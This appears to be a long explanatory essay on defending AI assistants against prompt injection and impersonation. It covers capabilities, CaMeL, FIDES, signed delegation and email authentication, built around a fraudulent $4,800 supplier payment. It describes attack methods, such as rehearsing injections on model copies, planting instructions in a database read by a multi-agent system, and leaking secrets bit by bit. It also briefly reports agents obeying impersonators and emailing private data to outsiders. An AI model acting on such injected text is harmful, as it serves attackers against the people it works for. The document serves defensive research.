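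Even where social engineering is the better precedent, assistants differ from employees in ways that mostly help the attacker. A clerk who has talked to the finance director every week for five years can recognise the director by more than a name and a confident manner. Apart from what it learned in training, a language model has only the text in front of it, and Ye and colleagues point out that anyone who edits this text changes everything the model remembers of the conversation. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, but these are also text, and Ash's notes did not help it recognise the returning impostor.

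Assistants also come in identical copies, and millions of people use the same few models. A trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next, who may have different habits or be more suspicious. Copies of a model can also behave differently, as the laboratory agents Doug and Mira showed, because a model's output involves some chance and each copy has its own instructions and history. But an attack that works half the time on one copy will probably work about half the time on others in the same situation. Having identical copies also helps defenders, because a developer can correct them all at once.

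The third difference is that an attacker with access to the same model as the victim can practise in private, whereas a swindler who telephones a firm can't practise on the clerk beforehand and gets only a few attempts before somebody becomes suspicious. Ye and colleagues estimate that someone could test thousands of versions of a web page in an hour to see which ones influence an agent. OpenAI rehearses attacks on its own browser agent. The Decoder describes an automated attacker that proposes an attack, tests it in a simulation that shows how the agent reasons and acts in response, and revises it before trying again.

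Rehearsal also makes it hard to know how safe a model is. Ye and colleagues report that skilled human attackers who could adapt their attempts almost always succeeded against leading models of late 2025, even though those models scored nearly perfectly on fixed tests. Newer models do somewhat better. In a May 2026 study, a set of automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4.

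David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack on the real system too, which leaves failed tool calls that a company can watch for. This would catch someone who practises on the company's own assistant, but not someone who has practised on another copy and needs to send the company only one email.

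## Capabilities as a remedy

An attacker who has rehearsed may need only one email to deceive a firm's AI assistant, so the firm needs some protection that still works after the assistant has been deceived. Capabilities can provide this because they limit what the assistant can do with its permissions, even when it treats an attacker as a legitimate user.

### How a capability protects the billing file

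A capability, in Hardy's sense, combines the name of a file with permission to write to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and a customer who wanted debugging output would give it another for his own file.

Typing BILL would no longer do harm, because the compiler would not accept a file name, and the customer has no capability for the billing file. STAT is safe for the same reason. The compiler needs no list of sensitive files, and it doesn't have to find out what each customer may do, which was Karp's objection to having it check.

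Hardy's company built an operating system called KeyKOS on this principle. The engineers had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage, but their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. Hardy was less impressed by systems that added capabilities to their existing access rules, and thought that some of them had mainly combined the disadvantages of both. Companies that add capabilities for their AI assistants could have the same problem, because their mailboxes, databases and bank accounts already have access rules of the older kind.

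### Narrowing and revoking

The holder of a capability can pass on a narrower version of it. For example, if the firm's assistant asks a specialised agent to pay one invoice, the assistant could give that agent a capability that covers only this invoice, and cancel it when the job is done.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, set out rules for such handovers. Each permission, or grant, records who holds it and for what purpose. It also records the kinds of data it covers (L), the permitted operations (O), the permitted destinations (S), and how many more times the holder may pass it on (d). An agent with grant p can create a new grant c only if the purpose of c falls within the purpose of p and

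L_c ⊆ L_p, O_c ⊆ O_p, S_c ⊆ S_p, d_c < d_p.

The new grant can therefore cover less than the old one but never more. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. Otherwise an agent might start a queued job after somebody had cancelled the task.

A program outside the language model checks every proposed action against these grants. In 45 simulated attacks on office tasks, one small open model tried to do what the attacker wanted 42 times and another 44 times, and the program stopped every attempt. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that any correct program of this kind would have stopped them, because each attack needed something the grant did not cover.

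The comparison with a fixed list of permitted destinations shows more clearly what capabilities add. In five cases an agent tried to act after the task had been cancelled, and in five others it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. The list allowed all ten actions, and DelegateGuard allowed none.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a similar program, which issues a narrower access token at each handover and ties it to the identity of the agent that receives it. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over an agent with one small job, in a company where 8,100 actions are possible. The attacker could perform all 8,100 with a single token that works everywhere, but an average of 1.5 with narrowed tokens.

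The size of that gap depends on the set-up, and a larger imaginary company would have widened it. The more important result is that the possible damage depended on the size of the job, not the size of the company. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is no reason to leave the checks out.

### The $4,800 payment with and without a capability

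Suppose the firm's assistant can pay any account. Its payment tool takes an account number and an amount, and the bank accepts any transfer that the balance covers. When the message about the new bank account arrives, the assistant believes it and writes a tool call with the new account number and $4,800, and the money goes to the fraudster.

Suppose instead that the firm's payment system issues a capability for each approved invoice before the assistant opens the mail. The one for this invoice pays the supplier's account on file, up to $4,800, and works once. To use it, the assistant writes a tool call that refers to the capability and gives an amount. The call has no field for an account number, so the assistant cannot use it to submit the fraudster's number. Since a model can write any text, including a reference to a capability it doesn't hold, the payment software has to confirm that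 the assistant holds the capability.

| What the assistant tries to do | With a general power to pay | With the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $4,800 to the new account | The fraudster gets the money | Impossible |
| Pay $48,000 to the account on file | The supplier gets too much | The software refuses |
| Pay the same invoice twice | The supplier gets too much | The software refuses the second payment |
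| Pay an approved invoice for goods that never came | The supplier gets the money | The supplier gets the money |

This protection does not depend on whether the assistant mistook the fraudster for the clerk, obeyed him knowing he was a stranger, or believed him. A firm can therefore use it before researchers settle why assistants obey the wrong party.

If the supplier really has changed banks, however, the assistant will send the money to the old account. Somebody has to update the account on file, and must first decide whether the message is genuine. The capability has moved this decision from the assistant to that person, which is an improvement only if that person is harder to fool.

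### What agent software checks today

Developers usually build assistants with ready-made software packages. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let the developer choose which tools an assistant has. This is the "capability gate" of the title, where "capability" means an ability and not what Hardy meant by the word. By default, none of them checks whether the business has approved the particular account or amount in a tool call.

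Mellafe Zuvic wrote a program called ScopeGate to fill this gap. It refuses a call unless the tool is on the operator's list, the account is approved, and the amount is below a ceiling. For actions that should happen only once, it also requires an identifier that helps prevent repeats. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, but ScopeGate refused the same call.

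It also refused 48 disguised or malformed calls, though an earlier version had accepted one of them. The amount in that call was "not a number" (NaN), a special value that never counts as greater than the ceiling, so the old check let it through.

One of the tests resembled business email compromise. Two cheaper models each tried to make an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. It also allowed all ten legitimate requests, but ten is too few to show how often it would wrongly refuse requests in ordinary use.

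Strictly speaking, ScopeGate uses a list of approved accounts rather than capabilities, because the model still writes the account number and the program checks it against the list. This has the same effect as a capability if the firm has only one supplier, but if it has forty, a message could still get the assistant to send one supplier's money to another. A capability tied to the invoice would prevent that.

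Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that these connections may involve several systems and organisations, not just a user and an application. An application often proves its permission with an access token, a string of characters that works like a key.

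The July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) require the application to name the server it wants a token for. Each server must check that the tokens it receives are meant for it, and must not pass them through to other services. This makes it harder for one service to use a token that a customer intended for another.

A token for the right server can still permit far too much there, such as every payment the server can make. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, the Model Context Protocol also has no rule for narrowing a token when one agent hands work to another. The protocol doesn't require tokens at all, since its *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional.

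Even a narrow permission does little good if the assistant can get the same result another way. For example, restricting an assistant to paying the account on file makes it no safer if it can also change which account is on file. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) looked for such routes in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and worked out which ones each agent could bring about in 13 configurations.

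OpenCode has a planning mode that blocks ordinary file editing. The agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in normal mode, because it could use the command line or pass the work to another agent. Gemini's planning mode removed the command line, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

Codex's "Full Access" mode was misleading in another way. It added only two outcomes to the 597 already possible, but it also let the assistant bring about 279 of those 597 without the reviewer they had previously required. A company therefore has to look at outcomes to learn what its assistant can do, because the names of modes and tools are a poor guide.

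### CaMeL: planning before reading

The firm could issue the $4,800 capability in advance because it already knew whom it wanted to pay. But an assistant often has to read something first. A user might ask it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The user wants the reminder to go to Bob, but the address is in an email that somebody else wrote.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a system called CaMeL for such tasks in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

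1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan in the form of a short computer program, which fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model returns an address, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the privileged model.
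4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. The policy for sending email might require a recipient the user trusts. This address came from an untrusted email, so unless it is already on a trusted list, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Willison proposed the division between the two models in 2023. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a tool call, because the model that reads the email has no tools and the model that chooses the tools never reads it. But Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that the email could still lead the quarantined model to return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. Without the policy check, the rest of the plan would then send the message to the attacker.

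To apply its policies, the interpreter records each value's source and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these records, which are called capabilities in CaMeL. They describe a piece of data and do not themselves give anyone the power to act, so they are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. CaMeL is closer to Hardy in giving the quarantined model no permissions that an attacker could use.

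Nikolaou and colleagues also give an example of a payment policy that forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This would block the payment to the fraudster's account, but it would also block most of the firm's ordinary payments if the assistant takes the amounts from suppliers' invoices. The firm would need a looser rule for amounts than for accounts, or a separate record of approved invoices.

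A policy in CaMeL applies to one tool call at a time, just before the call runs. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before anything runs, so a company can require, for example, that an approval always comes before a certain action. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model gets an explanation and tries again.

### Simpler designs

CaMeL is one of several designs that restrict an assistant before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, all based on the rule that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so each design gives up some usefulness.

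In the strictest design, the model picks actions from a fixed menu and never sees the results. A customer service assistant, for example, could choose between sending a link to the latest order and pointing the customer to the password page. Text in the results can't mislead the assistant, but this design also removes most of what makes a language model useful.

A less strict design lets the model see what its tool calls return, but only after it has fixed the list of calls. If a user asks the model to email today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, though it can change the email's contents. The planned steps must also be safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that if the plan includes general commands for finding and moving files, an attacker might use them to copy private files to a public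 folder.

In another of their examples, an assistant has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If a single model reads all the files, instructions in one malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker. In the safer design, a separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to the question of whether the file is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is then wrongly counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake one.

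### What CaMeL costs

Assistants complete fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. Most measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging, which researchers can run with or without planted attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an older model, with no defence. The model completed 83.0% of the ordinary tasks, and 57.7% of the attacks succeeded. The paper compares this with published figures for the same model with CaMeL, which completed 53.6% of the tasks with no successful attacks. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run.

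Other researchers got lower completion rates when they ran CaMeL themselves. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, though the adaptation may have caused some of the failures. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate on the banking tasks.

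CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a set of industrial tasks, with no policies switched on. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another step was needed, but the model could no longer change the plan.

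Filters that look for and remove injected instructions are often less disruptive. In a test on newly written cases, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. A filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. The filter seems like the better choice for an assistant that can do little harm.

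Willison replies that 99% is a failing grade in security because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. Benchmarks can't settle this disagreement. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero with a simple filter that kept 74% of ordinary tasks working, and they took this partly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. The better argument for CaMeL is that its design rules out certain attacks, however they are worded.

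Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can still leak secrets. Its interpreter sits inside an ordinary program that retries failed plans, so an attacker could learn a secret one bit at a time by watching which attempts the policy blocks. They built an alternative with mathematical proofs of what it protects. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks turned off.

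Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. They connected three protected agents and planted an instruction in a database that one of them read. The coordinating agent included a summary of the data in its request to the agent that sends messages. Although each agent followed its own rules, the messaging agent treated the whole request, including the untrusted text, as coming from its user. It therefore carried out the planted instruction and emailed private data to an outsider.

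One proposed solution is to send instructions and data through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with separate channels.

### Who decides what to permit

The clerk asks the assistant to pay whatever falls due by Friday. Somebody has to translate that request into narrow permissions, and a mistake in the translation can make the system fail even if everything else works. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside destination to otherwise narrow permissions, 30 of their 45 attacks succeeded, although the checking program worked as before. When they left out an operation that the task needed, the program blocked all 45 legitimate actions.

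The model that reads the mail shouldn't set or extend its own limits because, as Mellafe Zuvic argues, the text that corrupts a payment could then corrupt the limit as well. People would have to set the limits instead, and CaMeL's developers admit that users would need to write policies and keep them up to date. They also expect users who get too many approval requests to start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

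One answer is to let a model choose the permissions before it reads anything untrusted. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) includes results for a simple version, in which a model looks at the user's request and picks the tools the assistant may use. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the assistant completed about as many ordinary tasks as without the restriction.

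Another approach, used in *NOMOS* (2026), is to translate a company's written rules into automatic checks. In a small test with 16 ordinary tasks, these checks stopped every attack and lowered the completion rate by 8.3 percentage points. Choosing tools in advance let through 11.8% of attacks in the same test and lowered the completion rate by 20.8 points. That method is also too coarse to stop some fraud, because an assistant that pays invoices needs the payment tool, which is the only tool a fraudster needs.

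A firm that pays invoices can fairly easily write narrow permissions, because its supplier file and approved invoices already list the payees and amounts. A user who asks an assistant to "sort out my inbox" has no such record from which to write them.

### When the task depends on a stranger's text

Some requests leave part of the decision to an outsider. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. They argue that even here the order of the steps rarely has to depend on the email. The assistant can plan to read it, search the user's recent mail, and reply. But the email still determines what the assistant searches for, and a hidden instruction could lead the assistant to include something confidential in the reply.

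A plan can also contain branches, so that the assistant does one thing if an invoice is overdue and another if it isn't. This recovers some of the lost usefulness, and stronger models may be better at predicting which branches a plan will need. But branches also let an attacker influence which one the assistant takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case in which a planted text makes the quarantined model's answer depend on a secret. The answer selects the branch, so an outsider who sees which branch the assistant took learns something about the secret.

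A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding a tool call, but the attacker can still corrupt an answer that the assistant later uses. A permitted action can therefore carry false or secret content. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' longer tests, an unprotected agent leaked secrets in 38 of 45 attacked tasks, and an agent with DelegateGuard leaked them in 9. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read.

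Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no program of this type can prevent such leaks. Such a program checks who is acting, for what purpose, with what kind of data and to which destination, but not the content itself, so it must give the same answer for a comment that contains a secret as for a harmless one. The researchers recommend adding a content check. Used alone, their content check stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate actions, because those four also involved confidential material.

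The firm's capability has the same weakness. An assistant that can't send $4,800 to the new account can still forward the supplier's message to the clerk and add that the new bank details are correct. If the clerk believes the assistant, she may change the account on file herself, and the next payment will go to the fraudster without anyone exceeding their permissions.

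## Checking where an instruction came from

When an email reports new bank details, a clerk must check where it came from before updating the account on file, and an assistant must do the same before telling her the details are correct. The check should establish who sent the message, whether the sender is allowed to request the change, and what influenced the action the assistant proposes.

Even if the real supplier sent the message about the $4,800, the supplier has no right to direct the firm's payments. The clerk has that right, but when she tells the assistant to pay the supplier, the account number in the transfer may still come from a stranger.

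### Email and telephone authentication

The original design of email lets a sender put any address in the From line, just as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. Three standards now limit this, and mail servers can apply them before a person or an assistant sees the message.

Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the server delivering the message is on that list. But SPF checks a return address that most readers never see, so a fraudster could put his own domain there and the supplier's in the From line.

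In DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server uses a private key to add a digital signature to the message, and the signing domain's owner publishes the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts. The signing domain can differ from the one in the From line.

DMARC closes this gap. A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. Under the current version of the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a domain's owner can also state how it would like receivers to handle mail that fails and ask them for reports about the use of its domain name. Receivers still decide what to do with the mail.

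Google began requiring authentication from bulk senders in February 2024, and later reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users. Yet complaints of business email compromise to the FBI's complaint centre rose from about 21,500 in 2023 to 24,768 in 2025. The comparison is loose because the number of complaints also depends on how many victims report, and Google's rule was aimed at mass mailings. But there are at least two ways to impersonate a supplier without forging an address.

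A fraudster posing as a supplier can pass the email authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC by registering a domain that looks like the supplier's, perhaps with one letter changed. He owns this domain, so he can set up all three standards for it. He can also break into the supplier's real mailbox, in which case the supplier's own server sends and signs the message. DMARC also ignores the display name, which many mail programs show more prominently than the address.

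When a message passes the check, the firm therefore knows which domain it came from, but still has to know whether that domain is the supplier's. Software can catch a lookalike domain by comparing it with the one on file, and will do this more reliably than a tired clerk. The comparison can't detect a hijacked mailbox, because the message comes from the supplier's real domain.

Telephone companies in the United States and some other countries use a similar system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's company signs a statement about the calling number, and the recipient's company verifies the signature. In the strongest statement, the caller's company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. In a weaker one, it vouches only that it knows the customer, and in the weakest, only that it knows where the call entered its network. Older parts of the telephone network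 can't carry the signature, so some calls arrive without one.

This protects people only against false numbers. A scammer who rented one of the numbers that Tu and colleagues used for their fake payroll office could still have obtained the strongest statement.

### Signed instructions for agents

An AI assistant can have similar protection if the software around the model identifies who is speaking. In Ash's case, software could have checked the sender's permanent Discord ID on every message and refused owner-only commands from anyone else, whichever channel they used. This would stop someone using a lookalike name, but not someone who had taken over the owner's account.

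If the user's device signs each instruction with a private key, and software verifies the signature before the assistant acts, someone who steals the user's account also needs the key to impersonate them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reports that agents usually hold credentials that give broad access and can be copied, protected by controls that an attacker can persuade the agent to ignore. It proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, as passkeys do for people who log in to websites, and having a person sign a mandate that limits what the agent may do.

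Signing is harder when a task has many steps. An assistant may turn a request to analyse quarterly sales into a series of searches and requests to other agents, none of which the user signed. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing each derived request and linking it to the one it came from. A derived request can add restrictions but never remove any, much as DelegateGuard narrows permissions.

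*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes a scheme in which the user prepares the whole sequence of instructions in advance. The user's software computes a short fingerprint of the last block of instructions and puts it in the block before. It repeats this back to the first block, which is the only block the user signs. If anyone changes a later instruction, its fingerprint no longer matches, and the system refuses to run it. This takes less computation than signing every block, but the user has to know all the instructions before the work begins.

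Another protocol, described in *HDP* (2026), records how a person's authority passes from one agent to the next, with a signature at each handover. It uses short-lived tokens so that agents don't have to check a central list of cancelled permissions before every action. Presumably, a token that somebody wants to cancel could still be used until it expires.

Few agents have anything like this. *HDP* cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

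Some companies also sign what their models write. Without a signature, a message tagged as the model's own could have been written by someone else. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that its servers can verify it when an application sends it back. Google does the same for Gemini 3's reasoning and tool calls, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing.

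A signature shows that the sender knew a certain key. As *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) points out, a signature can't prove in advance that an action will be correct or safe. If a malicious email influences Claude's reasoning, for example, Anthropic's signature on that reasoning is still valid.

### Authority and influence

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who somebody is, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. Whether a sender may ask for something is a question of authorisation, and capabilities and access tokens deal with questions of this kind.

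Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on the subject, also use two graphs to separate authority from influence. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. Whatever decides whether to allow a tool call needs both graphs, because a request can be acceptable on one and wrong on the other.

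| | Delegation graph | Provenance graph |
|---|---|---|
| The $4,800 goes to the fraudster's account | In order: the firm let the assistant pay suppliers | Wrong: a stranger's email supplied the account number |
| An agent shows an employee everyone's salaries | Wrong: the employee had no right to see them | In order: the employee really made the request |

Signed delegation would not have prevented the $4,800 loss, because the clerk did ask the assistant to pay the supplier, and every signature from her to the payment tool could be genuine. *HDP*, by Surapani and colleagues, similarly says that its protocol can reject actions that lack valid human authorisation and show who was responsible for the rest, but doesn't prevent prompt injection.

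A mailbox appears in both graphs because the assistant has permission to read it and it contains text from strangers. This makes it easy to confuse permission to read a message with permission to act on it.

To build a provenance graph, software has to record the source of everything the model reads. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) proposes tagging each item with the channel, person and device it came from. The owner decides which pairs of person and device to trust, because trusting a whole channel would mean trusting every contact who can write to it. Anything new the assistant produces, such as a note in its memory, gets the tags of everything that contributed to it. The paper specifies this design and proves some of its properties, but does not test it in a working product.

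Tags on stored notes matter because an assistant may read a note weeks later, when nothing in the conversation shows that a stranger influenced it. Ash's memory linked to a set of editable rules, and a tag would have marked them as an outsider's text each time Ash read them.

### Biba's low-water mark

Software that tracks where text came from also needs a rule about what that text may affect. Kenneth Biba worked out several such rules in 1977 for American military computers. He was concerned with sabotage, whereas military security had mostly been about keeping secrets. Anyone might be allowed to read a database of transport routes, for example, but a change by the wrong person could still be disastrous.

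Biba gave every program and every file an integrity level, which is higher the more harm a malicious change could do. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a file with a lower level than its own drops to the file's level. Lecture slides from Purdue University write the new level of a program s, after it has read a file o, as

min(i(s), i(o)),

where i is the integrity level. The program may then change a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own. Nor may it start a more trusted program to do the job for it. Together these rules prevent information from a low-level file from reaching a high-level one, however many programs handle it on the way.

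Ordinary computers have used simpler versions of the idea. Windows Vista, for example, ran Internet Explorer at a low integrity level to keep an attacker who took over the browser through a web page from changing system files.

David C passes on a very similar rule for language models, which Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in a discussion on the social network X. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Privileges don't always form a neat ranking, so it is clearer to treat them as sets. If P is the set of things the assistant may do, and Q is the set of things the firm would let the author of the text do, then after reading the text the assistant may do only

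P ∩ Q,

the things that are in both sets. Reading an email from the finance director may leave the assistant's permissions as they were, but can't add to them.

Suppose the assistant may read the firm's mailbox, answer suppliers and make payments, while the sender of the message about the new account may only write to the firm. Their permissions don't overlap, so the assistant can't pay anyone after it opens the message. Biba's version gives the same result. If the clerk's instructions and the supplier file have level 2, outside mail has level 0, and payments require level 2, the assistant falls to min(2, 0) = 0 and the payment software blocks the payment.

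Like a capability, the rule works regardless of what caused the model's mistake. It depends only on what the model has read, so nobody has to recognise an attack.

However, the assistant also falls to 0 when it reads a genuine invoice. A firm that followed the rule literally would be safe from fraudulent emails, but its assistant could never read an invoice and then pay it. To solve this, the firm could have the assistant make all approved payments before it opens the mail, or have something else read the mail.

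### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system into which Microsoft researchers built the second solution. Information-flow control means attaching labels to data and restricting where the data can go.

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data. Anything the model produces from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result.

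Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of the second label. An agent answering Alex's mail has read a preview of the quarterly sales from Priya and a question about sales from Marco. Only Alex and Priya may read the preview, and only Alex and Marco may read the question, so only Alex may read an answer based on both. The labels therefore stop the agent from sending that answer to Marco without asking, even though no attacker is involved. If Priya had copied Marco on the preview, the agent could have answered him.

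Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows actions with real consequences only if everything that influenced them is trusted. Another allows sending data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model so that the model doesn't immediately lose its permissions. Like CaMeL, it stores the text in a variable and can pass it to a separate model that has no tools. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the main model read a variable later, but the main model then becomes untrusted itself.

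Sometimes the main model needs only a small part of the information. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to look through three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The assistant fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their text in a variable.
2. The separate model reads them and may answer only yes or no.
3. The main model reads this answer, which can carry one bit of information and therefore no instructions.
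4. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date and participants into another variable.
5. The main model calls the calendar tool with that variable, without having seen what is in it.

An attacker could still cause a false event or choose its details, so the policy rests on the assumption that a yes-or-no answer can do little harm. That seems reasonable for a calendar, but not for a question like "Has the supplier changed banks?"

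FIDES can also apply different rules to different parts of a tool call. For payments, the firm could require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted amount below a ceiling. The assistant could take the amount from an emailed invoice and the account number from the supplier file. If it tried to use the new account number from the message about the $4,800, the software would block the payment, because that number would still be labelled "untrusted" however many models had copied it. The firm would get most of what it wanted from the assistant, and the same rules would work for forty suppliers if the software also checked that the account belonged to the right one.

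Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their own count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. The checks stopped more attacks than the hiding did. With the checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, about as many as against a simple method that removes unneeded tools before the task starts. An ordinary agent with the same checks also stopped every attack, but it completed many fewer tasks than it did without them.

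| Ordinary tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with the same checks and 84% for the agent without checks. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables better and raised completion of the travel tasks to 68%. Some of the other failures were intentional, because many banking tasks tell the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

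The result of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew where the attacks would be, whereas a company has to guess. In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that data from a tool counts as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. Microsoft is considering treating unlabeled data as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would presumably block more ordinary work.

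Even a developer who remembers to label content has to decide how finely to label it. For GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Microsoft labels files from public projects as untrusted and files from private projects as trusted. But a member of a private project can paste in text from anywhere, so Microsoft is trusting a whole channel.

### Marks inside the prompt

It is much easier to mark outside text within the prompt and tell the model not to obey it. In the simplest version, the application puts an email between delimiters, such as a pair of tags. An attacker who knows the tags can include a closing tag in the email so that the text after it appears to be outside the email. The application can prevent this by choosing random delimiters each time or removing imitations from the email.

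Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, can mark the text throughout rather than only at its edges. The application might put a special character between all the words of an email, or encode the whole email in different symbols that the model can read. David C says that such methods can make injection harder, and that even simple tags can help.

Other designs build the separation into the model. StruQ, as Surapani and colleagues describe it, has one channel for instructions and another for data, and its developers train the model to act only on the first. Developers can also change the model's architecture so that each token carries an extra signal marking it as instruction or data. An attacker can't type this signal into an email the way he could type a tag.

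The model could still obey the email even if all of these marks were accurate. Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh a role tag inside a model, and Wang and colleagues' gap in the position numbers separated roles better but not completely. A label in FIDES contains the same information as a mark in the prompt, but ordinary software reads it and can block the tool call regardless of the model's output.

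Attackers who adapt to the marks are very successful. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks defeated a combination of StruQ and training on which instructions outrank others in 100% of attempts. Attacks in the same study got past 12 other defences of this general kind about as easily.

Marks are still somewhat useful alongside labels. They take almost no effort to add, they work even when no one has labelled the assistant's data, and they may prevent harm that a label policy permits, such as a misleading summary. But a firm that relied on them to protect its bank account would be trusting the part of the system that the attacker is trying to fool.

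### When everything becomes untrusted

Biba saw that the low-water mark would be awkward in practice because a program's level can only fall. One careless read could leave a program without access to files it needed to finish its work, and the only remedy was to restart it. Microsoft reports the same behaviour in its 2026 release, where a single untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it.

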